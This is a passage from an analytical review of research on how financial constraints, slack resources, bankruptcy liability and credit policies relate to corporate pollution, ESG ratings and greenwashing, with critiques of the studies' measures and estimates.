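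The timing of spills helps show whether low cash flow causes them. A link between the two in the same year might only mean that clean-up costs make firms poorer. But a spill can't reduce the previous year's cash flow, so the link with that year must have another explanation. Cohn and Deryugina also looked at the following year, because if spills were simply a symptom of a badly run firm, they should go with poor cash flow afterwards as well as before. They report no such link, which suggests that the shortage of money comes first. Their fuller calculations do show a weak link with the following year, significant only at the 10% level, which they attribute to clean-up costs that arrive a year late. The link with the previous year's cash flow remains in those calculations too.

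The causes of the spills also fit this account. Spills from equipment failure were more closely related to the previous year's cash flow, and spills from operator error to the current year's. This fits because neglected equipment may take a year to fail, while an overworked or badly trained employee can make a mistake at once.

Cohn and Deryugina also used two natural experiments, the 2004 tax holiday and the credit crisis that began in August 2007. Firms with foreign profits had about 0.03 fewer spills a year after the tax holiday. The credit crisis hurt firms that happened to have a lot of debt falling due just when lenders stopped lending. In the second and third years of the crisis, those firms had 0.025 to 0.036 more spills a year than similar firms with less debt falling due.

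Cohn and Deryugina describe these changes as 23% to 33% of the average of 0.11 spills per firm per year. That overstates the effect of the tax holiday, because the firms that benefited had been averaging 0.25 spills a year, so their spills fell by only about 12%. The tax-holiday result was also less robust than the crisis result. It lost statistical significance when Cohn and Deryugina compared firms only within the same industry, though it was significant again under a less demanding method.

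Spills nevertheless increase in good times. An extra percentage point of American economic growth was associated with about 15 more spills that year and 29 more the next, and firms with fast-growing sales also had more spills. Busier plants have more chances to spill something. In the model, better opportunities to expand also give a firm more reason to spend its limited money on expansion instead of prevention, so a fast-growing firm can skimp on prevention even as its revenue rises quickly.

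### Carbon emissions

Toxic chemicals harm people nearby, and American law regulates them heavily. Carbon dioxide emissions don't damage a firm's local standing in the same way, and many countries hardly restrict them, so a financially constrained firm has even less reason to pay to cut them. Ng, Wang and Yu (2023), in *Corporate Decarbonization under Financial Constraints*, studied 9,313 firms in 51 countries from 2005 to 2018. When their measure of constraint rose by one standard deviation, direct emissions rose by about 10%, and emissions per dollar of revenue by about 4%.

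These data are weaker than the American ones. The measure of constraint combines firm size and dividend payouts with two accounting indices, one of them the much-criticised KZ index. For companies that don't disclose their emissions, the data provider uses a model of the economy to produce estimates, which can't show whether a particular firm has put off buying a cleaner furnace.

Ng and colleagues support the result with outside events, such as cuts in a government's credit rating. Rating agencies usually don't rate a company above its own government, so when they downgrade a country, they tend to downgrade its strongest companies too, even if nothing about those companies has changed. Emissions rose at these companies compared with similar ones in the same country. They also rose at firms with a lot of debt falling due in the 2008 crisis. Oil and gas companies emitted less when oil prices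 were high, but this is weaker evidence because high prices change so much about how these companies operate.

Strict environmental rules reduced the effect of constraint on emissions, as the valve example would suggest for firms already under some pressure. Government support for green technology made no detectable difference. But Ng and colleagues measured support by public budgets for energy research and demonstration projects, so this finding may not apply to direct help for firms. A country can spend heavily on hydrogen research without helping its cement makers buy new kilns.

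Strict rules may also move some emissions abroad. The effect of constraint was larger for multinationals (13%) than for domestic firms (6%). When home rules were strict, constrained multinationals sold more through subsidiaries in countries with weaker rules and less through those at home. Ng and colleagues conclude that these firms moved their pollution, but the researchers had no emissions figures for individual subsidiaries and inferred them from sales.

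### Who pays for the clean-up after bankruptcy?

In the United States, how much a firm near bankruptcy risks by polluting depends on how courts treat clean-up orders under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reduces its debts. The company can shed a "claim", roughly a creditor's right to be paid money, but it may not be able to shed a duty to do something.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, trace how courts decided whether bankruptcy could wipe out a clean-up order. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the state had ordered Kovacs to clean up a hazardous waste site. When he failed to do it, the state sent in a receiver to take his assets, and he filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court decided that Ohio was really seeking money, so bankruptcy could wipe out the obligation. In *U.S. v. Whizco*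 (1988), an appeals court went further and treated a clean-up order as a claim if obeying it would force the defendant to spend money. Decisions like these left more for a bankrupt polluter's creditors and passed the cost of the clean-up to taxpayers.

A federal court in Illinois took a different view in July 2008. The government wanted Apex Oil's successor to clean up a site that the company had contaminated before its bankruptcy in the 1980s. Apex argued that it would have to pay other firms about $150 million to do the work, which made the order a claim that the bankruptcy had discharged. The court ruled that the duty survived because the government had sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a hazardous-waste law that let it demand a clean-up but not a payment instead. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010.

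Chen and colleagues compared 563 public companies, which owned 5,575 plants, before and after the 2008 decision. They focused on companies that were closer to bankruptcy than their peers and produced a lot of the waste the law covers. The share and bond prices of these companies fell, and lenders charged them more. The companies also did more to prevent pollution and released less of the covered chemicals. Their releases of other chemicals did not change, and neither did the behaviour of heavy polluters in better financial health. The financial crisis was worsening at the same time, but it should have affected all chemicals alike.

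These companies polluted less even though borrowing became more expensive for them, which Xu and Kim's evidence suggests should have increased their pollution. The change in liability therefore outweighed the higher cost of borrowing. Chen and colleagues think that creditors, who now stood to lose from a clean-up, pressured the companies. They also cite Aymeric Bellon's finding that pollution increased after the opposite kind of change, a 1996 law that protected secured lenders from liability for their borrowers' pollution.

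*Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024) studies companies approaching bankruptcy, using satellite images to measure flaring at American oil and gas wells completed between 2012 and 2022. Flaring means burning off the gas that comes up with the oil, which saves the cost of equipment and a pipeline to capture it. Flaring was most likely just before a company filed for Chapter 11 and dropped sharply afterwards. The sudden drop fits better with a company that gambles while its creditors carry the risk, and stops once it has dealt with its debts, than with a simple shortage of cash, though a shortage might explain the earlier rise.

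The link between distress and pollution was also stronger in states where companies saw a higher risk of legal liability. Xu and Kim found that financial constraint, by contrast, had more effect where enforcement was weak. The difference makes sense if high liability restrains healthy companies but not distressed ones that don't expect to pay. Bellon and Boualam add that distressed companies pollute more for their size but also shrink, so cutting off polluters' financing may do little to reduce their total pollution.

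### When more money doesn't mean less pollution

If a shortage of money causes pollution, giving polluters money might reduce it, and some evidence on borrowing supports this. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied state laws that made it easier for companies to borrow by protecting lenders' rights over certain assets. Toxic emissions fell at companies that gained better access to debt, especially those that had found it hard to borrow. They also fell more at companies whose big investors had long horizons and cared about the environment, so the effect of money may depend partly on whether investors monitor how the company spends it.

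Lending terms can also favour dirty investment. Andersen (2014), in *Essays on Financial Market Imperfections and the Environment*, argues that firms with limited credit buy too many physical assets, such as machines and buildings, because they can pledge these as collateral, unlike training and research. These firms end up with more equipment relative to everything else, and pollute more intensively. On this account, the remedy would be to let firms borrow against other things, since larger loans secured on equipment would not help.

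Public money also produces mixed results. A 2026 comparison of green loans and green subsidies, *Government Environmental Financial Assistance and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found that polluting American firms with larger subsidies later did more to reduce non-toxic waste and released a smaller share of both their toxic and non-toxic waste. Yet their toxic waste and pollution increased relative to production. Larger loans were not associated with any of these changes, but they were associated with fewer later violations of EPA rules.

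A firm can release a smaller share of its waste and still pollute more. Suppose a plant produces 100 tonnes of toxic waste and releases 60% of it, or 60 tonnes. It then receives a subsidy for treatment equipment. It installs better equipment but also switches to a dirtier process, so for the same output it now produces 150 tonnes of waste and releases 50% of it, or 75 tonnes. Pollution rises even though the plant spent the subsidy as intended.

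These are associations, and firms that seek subsidies may already be planning dirtier production. Loans may also go to firms that were already more careful, or lenders may insist that borrowers obey the law because they want to be repaid. Still, the comparison gives reason not to conclude from Xu and Kim's result that any extra dollar will reduce pollution. The firms in their study received money they could spend as they chose, and many faced regulators who gave them a reason to spend some of it on pollution control.

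The evidence that tight money reduces environmental action is therefore strong, at least for American firms whose pollution carries some penalty. Data on emissions and spills don't show whether it also leads firms to make more green claims. Goetz comes closest to testing this, because the study also includes environmental ratings, which the data firm Thomson Reuters compiles from company reports, websites and news. The ratings of firms that relied more on long-term debt improved after the Federal Reserve's programme, while their plants' emissions fell. If these firms had previously been covering for their pollution with green claims, we might expect their ratings to have changed less. But the ratings mix what firms do with what they disclose, so they can't settle the question.

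## Do firms with money to spare act, or only score better?

Most research on what firms do with spare money relies on ratings of social responsibility. Firms with more money usually have better ratings, and in two of three natural experiments the ratings of constrained firms rose when money became easier to get. But firms can earn rating points for policies, programmes and reports as well as for polluting less, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a firm has done anything costly.

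### Ratings and constraint in the S&P 500

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction that less constrained firms spend more on goodness, using companies in the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2008. Their ratings came from Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini & Co. (KLD), whose analysts gave companies one point for each strength and one for each concern on a fixed list. The environmental list had five strengths, including a strong pollution-prevention programme, and six concerns, including toxic emissions and breaches of environmental regulations. Hong and colleagues added up the strengths in six categories (environment, community, diversity, employee relations, products and governance) and subtracted the concerns. The average score was about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

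Less constrained firms did have better scores. After controlling for year and industry, a KZ index one standard deviation lower went with a score 0.16 points higher. That is about 7% of the standard deviation of the scores, or roughly the effect of one firm in six gaining a single strength. Firms that had not bought back any shares scored 0.23 points lower than the rest. The strongest link was with bond ratings, where an improvement of about three grades went with a score 0.45 points higher, though some of this may reflect distress. None of these results changed much when Hong and colleagues compared firms of similar market value.

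### The dot-com test

Hong and colleagues used the internet boom of 1996–2000 to test whether a lack of money lowered firms' ratings. If it did, non-technology firms that had been constrained in the early 1990s should have caught up during the boom, when shares were easy to sell, and fallen behind again afterwards.

Constrained firms did catch up during the boom. Each extra point on the early KZ index was associated with a gain of 0.165 rating points relative to other years. Across the full sample, each point was associated with a rating 0.13 points lower, so cheap equity roughly eliminated the disadvantage. By the same comparison, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between firms with good and bad bond ratings. The share buyback results don't fit this pattern of catching up, because firms that had not bought back shares scored about the same as the others in ordinary years and moved ahead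 of them in the boom.

The test assumes that constrained firms had no other reason to improve more than their peers in those five years. They might have been improving steadily all along, in which case they would look better in the boom than before it, but worse than afterwards. Hong and colleagues checked for this by comparing the boom separately with the years before and the years after. The two estimates were close, at 0.152 and 0.172 for the KZ index.

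The same check helps with firms that dropped out of the sample. If constrained firms with expensive good works tended to drop out after the boom, the group's average would fall even if no firm changed its behaviour. That could explain a fall after the boom but not the rise at its start, because no new firms joined the sample.

The rise is better established than the fall, because none of the three comparisons with the years after the boom is statistically significant at the 5% level. The check also can't rule out another cause that came and went with the boom. For example, American employers were short of workers in the late 1990s, so a firm that had treated its staff badly might have had to improve. Against this explanation, almost every category of the ratings, including the environment, moved in the same direction, although the estimates for single categories were imprecise.

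Hong and colleagues also looked at share prices firm by firm. When the market value of a constrained firm doubled relative to its book value, its rating rose by about 0.13 points. The rating of an unconstrained firm hardly changed. This is consistent with constrained firms needing to sell shares to pay for good works. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant when the study used buybacks to measure constraint.

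Cheap equity in the boom barely affected constrained firms' capital spending, meaning spending on machines and buildings. Their research spending rose by up to $49 million a year, about 14% of the average, but that estimate is imprecise. Hong and colleagues conclude that social responsibility depends more on spare money than investment does, because social responsibility is not central to the business. However, their model allows a constrained firm to put most of any new money into capital, as it did in the worked example earlier. If ratings rose while capital spending hardly changed, raising them may have cost firms little.

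### Two more events, with opposite results

When an American company goes bankrupt, the court stops lenders from seizing their collateral while the company reorganises. A company can get round this by selling assets to a separate legal entity, which borrows against them and stays out of the bankruptcy. But a judge may decide that the sale was really a loan and freeze those assets too. Between 1997 and 2005 seven states passed laws that made such decisions less likely, which made it easier for firms to borrow.

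Attig (2023), in *Relaxed Financial Constraints and Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that these laws raised the responsibility scores of the firms they covered. The scores rose more at firms that had been constrained and at firms that went on to borrow more, as we would expect if money was the cause. But scores for products fell. Attig suggests that constrained firms had prioritized their products, and focused on them less once they could afford other things.

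The 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits produced a different result. Rusinova and Wernicke (2016), in *Access to Finance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, searched the filings of 908 American companies and identified 253 that had brought profits home under the scheme. Among these, KLD ratings rose by about one point at the least constrained firms, while the number of KLD strengths fell by about 0.8 at the most constrained firms. The number of concerns did not change significantly in either group.

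Rusinova and Wernicke interpret this as signalling, in which constrained firms use good works to persuade financiers that they are low-risk, and cut back when they no longer need to. If so, a shortage of money makes firms do more of whatever earns strengths, which is the opposite of what Hong and colleagues and Attig found. The studies may cover different firms, because Rusinova and Wernicke measured constraint with a different index and the common measures overlap very little.

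Yet toxic releases and spills both fell after the same tax holiday. Some firms may therefore have cleaned up their plants while cutting back on the activities that won them praise. The samples differ too much to show that the same firms did both, but the contrast is a reason not to use ratings as a proxy for conduct.

The higher ratings of the least constrained firms, meanwhile, favour slack-resources theory over the Hong model.

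### Which resources are spare?

Management scholars distinguish two kinds of slack, or spare resources, and a firm can have both. Managers can redirect unabsorbed slack, such as cash in the bank, at once. Absorbed slack, such as surplus staff or generous overheads, is already built into running costs and is much harder to put toward a water-treatment plant.

Among 1,299 listed Chinese firms, those with more unabsorbed slack had better social performance scores, while those with more absorbed slack had worse ones. State ownership weakened the benefit of unabsorbed slack. National institutions may also matter. De Roo, Wickert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining the financial slack–corporate social performance relationship across countries* that the link between slack and social performance is not inherently positive or negative.

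American results also vary with the kind of slack. Shahzad, Mousa and Sharfman (2016), in *The implications of slack heterogeneity for the slack-resources and corporate social performance*, found that financial, human resource and innovation slack had divergent effects on social performance. Financial slack may have reduced social performance, even though it should be the easiest kind to spend on good causes.

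Melo (2012), in *Slack‐resources hypothesis*, found that better past financial performance led to better social performance among 624 listed American companies from 2001 to 2007. The firms directed resources to particular areas, such as community relations, employees or the environment, instead of improving in every area. A rise in the total score is therefore weak evidence of better environmental performance. Melo measured financial performance by market value added, the amount by which a firm's market value exceeds the capital that investors have put into it. A firm that is successful by this measure may still have no cash to spare.

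Braune, Hikkerova and Boncori, in *Les dirigeants utilisent-ils les ressources financières non engagées disponibles à leur discrétion*, came closer to measuring spare cash. They used the current ratio, which divides the assets a firm expects to turn into cash within a year by the bills it must pay within a year. This measure is still imperfect, because unsold stock also raises the ratio. Among 404 industrial companies in the S&P 500 from 2009 to 2016, firms with higher current ratios later had better social scores, but their environmental scores did not improve. Braune and colleagues suggest that firms budget for environmental work because the law requires it, so spare cash makes no difference. That may be true of compulsory work, but a firm could use spare cash to do more than the law requires.

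Heubeck and Ahrens (2024), in *Governing the Responsible Investment of Slack Resources in Environmental, Social, and Governance*, did find an environmental effect. They followed 165 companies from the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology, between 2010 and 2021, using ESG scores from 0 to 100. Their measure of slack, *S*, averages an absorbed part (selling and administrative costs as a share of sales) and an unabsorbed part (based on the current ratio and the ratio of equity to liabilities). The unabsorbed part accounted for most of the effect. Scores rose with slack up to a point and then fell:

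$$\text{Difference in ESG score} = 5.858\,S - 1.023\,S^2$$

An *S* of 1, which is about average, adds 4.8 points compared with having no slack. The gain peaks at 8.4 points when *S* is 2.86, then falls to 3.7 when *S* is 5, which is less than at the average. Environmental scores followed a similar curve, but governance scores did not respond to slack. The turning point is very uncertain. Heubeck and Ahrens report a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.64 for it, which covers nearly the whole range of slack in their sample, and most of their firms had low slack. The data are therefore much better evidence for the effect of a little more slack than for the effect of far too much.

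### Good works or good standing?

Slack-resources theory assumes that managers with spare money will spend some of it on real improvements. But agency theory, which studies managers who put their own interests ahead of their shareholders', suggests that spare money relieves pressure on managers, who may then become complacent or spend it on pet projects. Heubeck and Ahrens think this explains why ESG scores fall when slack is very high.

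Agency theory can also explain the opposite result. A manager who wants recognition may spend more on social responsibility, as Heubeck and Ahrens acknowledge. Since a selfish manager might either neglect the firm's ESG score or inflate it, a change in the score can't confirm or rule out the theory. A better test would use an event that changed how much managers cared about profit without changing how much cash they had. Hong and colleagues mention early work along these lines by Cheng, Hong and Shue, who used the 2003 cut in American dividend tax and close shareholder votes on governance.

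What a firm buys may also indicate whether it is acting or only scoring better. Managers who want praise have good reason to choose a donation or an award-winning programme over a safety valve that nobody outside the plant will notice. Oversight may restrain them. Gong and Wang found significant falls in emissions only where environmentally minded institutions held a large share of the company.

Responsibility committees are supposed to provide such oversight from inside the firm. In the Nasdaq-100 sample, the share of firms with one rose from 39% in 2010 to 87% in 2021, and having one was associated with an ESG score about 7.5 points higher. But an extra unit of slack was associated with only 0.3 more points at firms with a committee, compared with 2.5 more at firms without one. Heubeck and Ahrens had expected the opposite, because they thought committees would steer spare money towards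 good works.

Heubeck and Ahrens suggest that committees may lack the authority to direct spending or may focus on preventing misconduct. Another possibility is that a firm gains points just for setting up a committee, even if the committee never changes a decision, because the governance part of an ESG score covers the firm's responsibility strategy.

### What raises a rating

The same doubt applies to every study that relies on ratings. Suppose a chemical company has one environmental concern, for toxic emissions. It launches a pollution-prevention programme that impresses KLD and starts selling a product that helps customers save water. Its environmental score rises from −1 to 1, even if its emissions don't change. A rival gains nothing if it halves its emissions but still releases enough to keep the concern. When scores are added across all six categories, a company could also make up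 for a new environmental violation by giving generously to charity.

This objection applies less to KLD's concerns than to its strengths, because some of the concerns draw on government records of violations and toxic releases. Other ratings depend more on what firms publish. Braune and colleagues used ratings that draw on annual and responsibility reports, as well as news coverage and campaigners' websites. The Chinese research relies on a system in which experts mark companies' responsibility reports out of 100, with 20 marks for technique.

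Collecting data, writing a thorough report and answering a rating agency's questions take staff and consultants, which a firm with spare money can afford. Such firms could therefore get higher ratings even if they did no more than poorer ones. This could explain the findings of Melo, Shahzad and colleagues, Braune and colleagues, and Heubeck and Ahrens, as well as the Chinese results.

The dot-com test gives good reason to think that money raised firms' ratings, but not that it changed what they did. It is also evidence against a simple version of the claim that financially constrained firms earn a good reputation through talk. If talk were enough to earn a high rating, and constrained firms talked more, they should have had better ratings than their peers, but in the S&P 500 they had worse ones.

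The strongest evidence of real action comes from Gong and Wang, who tested how the laws that Attig studied affected toxic releases. Releases at the affected companies' plants fell by 20.8% on average, and the decline was clear from the third year after a law took effect. The delay makes sense if firms needed time to borrow, buy equipment and install it. Production growth did not change significantly, and emissions fell relative to output, so the plants were not simply making less. Firms also started more pollution-reduction projects, spent more on complying with environmental rules and obtained more patents for green technology.

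Local conditions are unlikely to explain these results. The laws applied based on the parent company's state of incorporation, and 94% of the plants were in a different state. Gong and Wang could therefore compare plants in the same state and industry whose parents were subject to different laws. Plants report their own releases, but a better-written sustainability report would not lower those figures.

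By contrast, Lyu, Shan and Tang (2025), in *Does traditional debt financing hurt the environment?*, found that traditional debt financing is associated with more pollution. The results may differ because a firm that chooses to take on debt may be about to expand a dirty plant, whereas the state laws made borrowing easier for firms whether or not they had such plans.

Evidence from the Federal Reserve's 2011 programme, which made long-term borrowing cheaper, also passes this test. In *Financing Conditions and Toxic Emissions*, Goetz reports that the extra pollution-control work was concentrated in projects that needed a lot of capital, and that only these projects helped firms comply with the law again. Such projects are substantive measures, and a firm short of money would have the most trouble affording them.

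These results apply more to firms escaping a shortage of money than to firms with money to spare, because the state laws mattered most to companies that had struggled to borrow. For firms that already had enough money, the evidence still consists mostly of ratings. After the 2004 tax holiday, these firms' ratings showed more strengths but no fewer concerns.

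## Do cash-strapped firms greenwash more?

Firms pollute more when they are short of money, but they might do so without making more green claims. Several studies, most of them Chinese, find more greenwashing among firms that are short of money or heavily in debt. But in Europe, companies publicly accused of greenwashing tend to hold more cash than their peers. The studies disagree partly because they measure greenwashing differently. The most common measure rises whenever a firm does less for the environment, even if its claims stay the same.

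Zhang's 2022 article *Are firms motivated to greenwash by financial constraints?* covers large firms in 47 countries and territories and measures greenwashing as standardised disclosure minus standardised performance. *The Relationship Between Financial Leverage and ESG Disclosure on Greenwashing* (Noor and Sari, 2026) reports that Zhang found financial limitations, including high debt, made firms more likely to greenwash.

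### What a wider gap can mean

Suppose a firm scores 60 for disclosure and 50 for performance, while its peers average 50 on both with a standard deviation of 10. Its gap is 1. The firm then runs short of money and puts off replacing an old furnace, so its performance score falls to 40. The gap doubles to 2, though the firm discloses no more than before.

Several other changes would have the same effect:

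| What happens | Disclosure | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 50 | 1 |
| The firm does less and says the same | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| The firm does the same and says more | 70 | 50 | 2 |
| The firm does less and says more | 65 | 45 | 2 |
| The firm does more and says much more | 75 | 55 | 2 |
| The firm does less and says less | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| The firm changes nothing, but its peers' average performance rises to 60 | 60 | 50 | 2 |

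A firm replaces action with talk only if it does less and says more. We have good evidence that financial constraints increase pollution, so we should expect a wider gap between what constrained firms say and what they do, even if the constraints don't affect what they say. Zhang's result is therefore weak evidence that financial constraints make firms talk more.

A firm that keeps advertising a clean record after its environmental performance worsens is still greenwashing. But a firm that openly reports its rising emissions would keep its disclosure score of 60 and appear to greenwash as much as one that hides them.

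### Penalties that firms left out

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Financial constraints and corporate greenwashing strategies in China*, used a better measure: whether companies disclosed their environmental penalties. Listed companies disclosed 13.6% of the penalties that Chinese authorities imposed on them in 2017 and 2018. Companies with more debt were more likely to hide their penalties, and Xia and colleagues attribute this mainly to those companies' need for future investment and financing.

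This measure has two advantages over a score. A regulator decides whether an offence took place, so a company can't improve its record by writing a better report. The measure also separates what a firm says from what it does. If debt only made firms pollute more, it would raise the number of penalties without lowering the share firms disclose. Suppose two firms receive ten penalties each, and the one with little debt discloses three while the indebted one discloses one. They have the same number of penalties, so more pollution can't explain the indebted firm's lower share.

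However, the study is about firms that stay silent about their fines, and a firm that hides a fine may not make any green claims. Indebted firms might also collect many small fines that they consider too minor to report. And heavy debt may only mean that lenders are willing to lend to a firm, not that it is short of cash.

Two other Chinese studies suggest that firms without spare money respond worse to pressure from regulators. Li, Zhong and Shahab (2025) studied listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2014 to 2020 and found that penalties for environmental violations reduced greenwashing more at firms with greater financial slack. One explanation is that these firms could afford to fix the problem, which brought their conduct closer to their claims.

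*Going green or greenwashing* uses data on listed firms from 2009 to 2020 to study the effects of a national network of air-quality monitors. It reports that the network increased greenwashing in the short run, while monitoring and enforcement were still limited. Highly financially constrained firms were particularly prone to this, as were firms far from a monitoring station. A firm has an obvious reason to exaggerate if it feels pressure to look cleaner, can't pay for cleaner equipment and doesn't expect anyone to check.

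### When banks cut off polluters

In 2012 China's banking regulator told banks to classify customers by environmental risk and to refuse credit to high-risk customers that did nothing to reduce it. This reduced lending to some firms and gave them a reason to look greener.

*Corporate Greenwashing Unexpectedly Caused by the Green Credit Policy* (2024) uses 35,885 yearly observations of listed Chinese firms between 2008 and 2023. It counts a firm as more exposed to the policy if it was in a restricted industry and relied on outside money to fund its capital spending. Its measure of greenwashing compares talk with spending:

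$$\text{Greenwashing} = \frac{\text{number of positive items disclosed}}{\ln(\text{environmental investment}+1)}$$

The number of items ranges from zero to seven, and the items include environmental awards, staff education and compliance with emission standards. The investment figure comes from audited annual reports, so it is harder to embellish.

After 2012 this ratio rose more at the exposed firms, and their bank credit fell. The ratio rose less at state-owned firms, which banks may have treated more leniently, and at firms that could get credit in other ways, such as by paying suppliers late or taking customers' money in advance. We would expect this pattern if a shortage of money led firms to greenwash.

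But the ratio has the same basic problem as the gap. The study concludes that positive disclosure grew faster than environmental investment, which could happen even if firms invested more. That would still be worrying, but it wouldn't mean that firms were replacing investment with disclosure.

The formula is also flawed. It can't score firms that invest nothing, the most obvious greenwashers, because its denominator is then ln(1), which is zero. The results also depend on the unit of currency. If a firm halves its investment from 10 million yuan to 5 million and its disclosures stay the same, the ratio rises by about 4% when researchers enter investment in yuan, but by 34% when they enter it in millions of yuan.

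The estimates of how much bank credit matters are also inconsistent. The policy's effect on the ratio is 2.13 in the main results but only 0.19 after the study accounts for bank credit, which implies that lost credit explains about nine-tenths of the effect. But the study also estimates that the policy reduced its measure of credit by 0.081 and that each unit of lost credit raised the ratio by 0.502. Multiplying these gives an effect through lost credit of just 0.04. The size of the result is therefore unreliable, though its direction is plausible.

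### When green loans became cheaper

From 2017, Chinese local governments began paying some or all of the interest on green loans. In *Does fiscal and financial green policy coordination curb corporate "greenwashing"?*, Fang and Liu (2025) studied the effect on greenwashing using 12,588 yearly observations of listed firms from 2011 to 2022. They measured greenwashing as the gap between Bloomberg's ESG disclosure score and an ESG performance rating from the Chinese provider Sino-Securities.

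The gap fell by 0.088, or about 8% of a standard deviation, at firms in places with the subsidy, relative to firms elsewhere. Fang and Liu then divided firms by the Whited–Wu index, which, like the KZ index, estimates financial constraint from accounting data. The gap fell by 0.192 at the more constrained firms and by a statistically insignificant 0.059 at the others.

Fang and Liu's comparison of the two groups is weak evidence that money matters most to firms that lack it. They describe splitting the sample at the median each year, which should produce groups of similar size, but their groups have 2,442 and 9,514 observations. They also report that the difference between the groups is significant at the 1% level. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests instead that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

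The main result is also less secure than it looks. As a check, Fang and Liu reran their analysis as if the policy had started three years early. A false date should produce no effect, but the gap fell by 0.073, almost as much as with the true date. This estimate narrowly misses significance at the 10% level. However, their year-by-year comparison shows no significant difference between the two sets of firms before the policy began.

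If the policy did reduce greenwashing, it might have done so by giving firms the money to improve their environmental performance, or by making exaggeration riskier. Outside assessors had to certify a project as green before the government would pay, and banks faced penalties if the money went to harmful projects. The cement maker from the earlier example would have had the money to buy its kiln and a reason not to exaggerate how clean it was.

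Some evidence suggests that money played a role. Firms in places with the subsidy became 3 percentage points more likely to receive a green loan, and their green borrowing rose by 1.7% of their assets. But the chance of a green loan rose by about 7 points among firms whose gaps had been narrower than the median in 2016 and fell by about 5 points among those with wider gaps. The firms that had greenwashed most were therefore less likely to get the money, so if they greenwashed less, it probably wasn't because of cheaper credit.

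Other results also support scrutiny as the explanation. An outside check should matter most at firms that disclose little about how they manage their environmental impact, and the gap fell by 0.182 at those firms but by only 0.018 at more open ones. Fang and Liu also compared these subsidies with direct government grants for green projects. Firms with wider gaps were slightly more likely to receive a grant, and the new policy didn't change that. But they became very slightly less likely to receive an interest subsidy, which has to pass through a bank.

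Scrutiny therefore seems to explain at least part of the fall in the gap. To separate its effect from that of cheaper credit, researchers would need a policy that made credit cheaper without requiring environmental checks. It would also help to compare how far the gap fell at firms that received loans and at firms that banks turned down.

At least some of the change seems to have been in what firms said. Fang and Liu built a second measure from the firms' own reports, based on how many relevant topics the reports left out and how often they covered a topic without substance. This measure also fell.

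### Does debt encourage greenwashing or restrain it?

Debt gives firms a reason to impress their lenders, but lenders may also check what firms say. Xia and colleagues found that indebted Chinese firms hid more penalties, and Fang and Liu's results partly agree. When a firm's liabilities rose by 10 percentage points of its assets, its greenwashing gap widened by about 0.025. However, the gap also widened when a firm's profits or operating cash flow increased. The debt result suggests that poorer firms greenwash more, while the other two suggest that richer firms do.

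By contrast, Noor and Sari found that indebted companies greenwashed less, though they had expected them to greenwash more. They studied energy companies on the Indonesian stock exchange from 2021 to 2023, and measured greenwashing as a standardised index of green communication minus a standardised index of green practice. They suggest that creditors monitor companies and impose financial discipline, which leaves less room for misleading claims.

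Noor and Sari's explanation is reasonable, but they did not observe any monitoring. Their sample is also very small. They started with 96 observations of 32 companies and removed 21 observations as outliers, which is risky in a study of greenwashing because the worst offenders may be among them. The sample also leaves out companies that had not published a sustainability report three years in a row, and company size is the only control variable.

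Both findings could still be correct, because banks are more likely than scattered bondholders to monitor a firm, and total debt doesn't separate bank loans from bonds. Comparing firms that owe similar amounts to different kinds of lender would test the monitoring explanation better than measuring total debt in another country.

### Who gets accused?

Eckberg (2025), in *Sustainability performance and corporate greenwashing*, started from accusations instead of scores. Eight research assistants searched the web, campaigners' sites and social media for claims that companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index had greenwashed between 2011 and 2023. They found 1,254 sources and kept 898 after checking for quality and duplication. Four researchers rated each of these from 0 (no greenwashing) to 1 (greenwashing), and the source's severity score was the average of their ratings.

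The final sample has 6,654 yearly observations of 746 companies, and about 6% of the observations (377) include accusations. Companies with more cash had higher severity scores. An increase in cash from 10% to 20% of a company's assets was associated with a score about 0.012 higher, which is substantial compared with the sample average of about 0.04. Debt and return on assets showed no significant link with greenwashing. *Determinants and forecasting of corporate greenwashing behavior* (Eckberg, Dorfleitner and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the research, also reports the link with cash.

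Eckberg interprets this through agency theory, arguing that managers with plenty of cash may greenwash to improve the company's reputation and may worry less about being found out. Eckberg cites a 2023 paper by Zhang, separate from the 47-country study, in which constrained companies were less likely to greenwash.

These results count against the idea that companies greenwash mainly because they are short of money, but they are based on accusations, which may not match actual greenwashing. Someone has to notice a company before accusing it, and campaigners have good reason to target a rich company that can afford to change. Consumer brands also attract a lot of attention, and makers and sellers of non-essential consumer goods and services accounted for 29% of the accusations. Eckberg allowed for size, industry and the number of analysts following each company, but these can't fully capture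 how attractive a company is as a target.

Cash is also an ambiguous sign of wealth, since a company may build up savings because it expects lenders to turn it away. The index contains some of Europe's largest listed companies, and few of them are likely to be as constrained as a small manufacturer that no bank will lend to. The lack of a link with debt is therefore weak evidence about firms like that.

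Eckberg then tested whether company data could predict accusations a year ahead. The models learned from 2012 to 2022 and made forecasts for 386 companies in 2023, of which 43 faced accusations. How well they did depends on how much worse it is to miss a greenwasher than to suspect an innocent company:

| Forecast for 2023 | Accused companies found (of 43) | Other companies wrongly flagged (of 343) |
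|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous year's accusations | 24 | 19 |
| Best model if a miss is 9 times as costly as a false alarm | 33 | 36 |
| Best model if a miss is 99 times as costly | 43 | 184 |

The last model flagged every accused company, but it also flagged more than half of the others. Its most influential predictors were how much a company disclosed, its problems with energy management, its previous greenwashing score and its size. Of the 20 predictors that Eckberg ranks, cash came 16th and debt 17th, and return on assets was not among them. An investor trying to predict which large European company would be accused next would learn much more from last year's accusations than from companies' balance sheets.

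### The choice of rating

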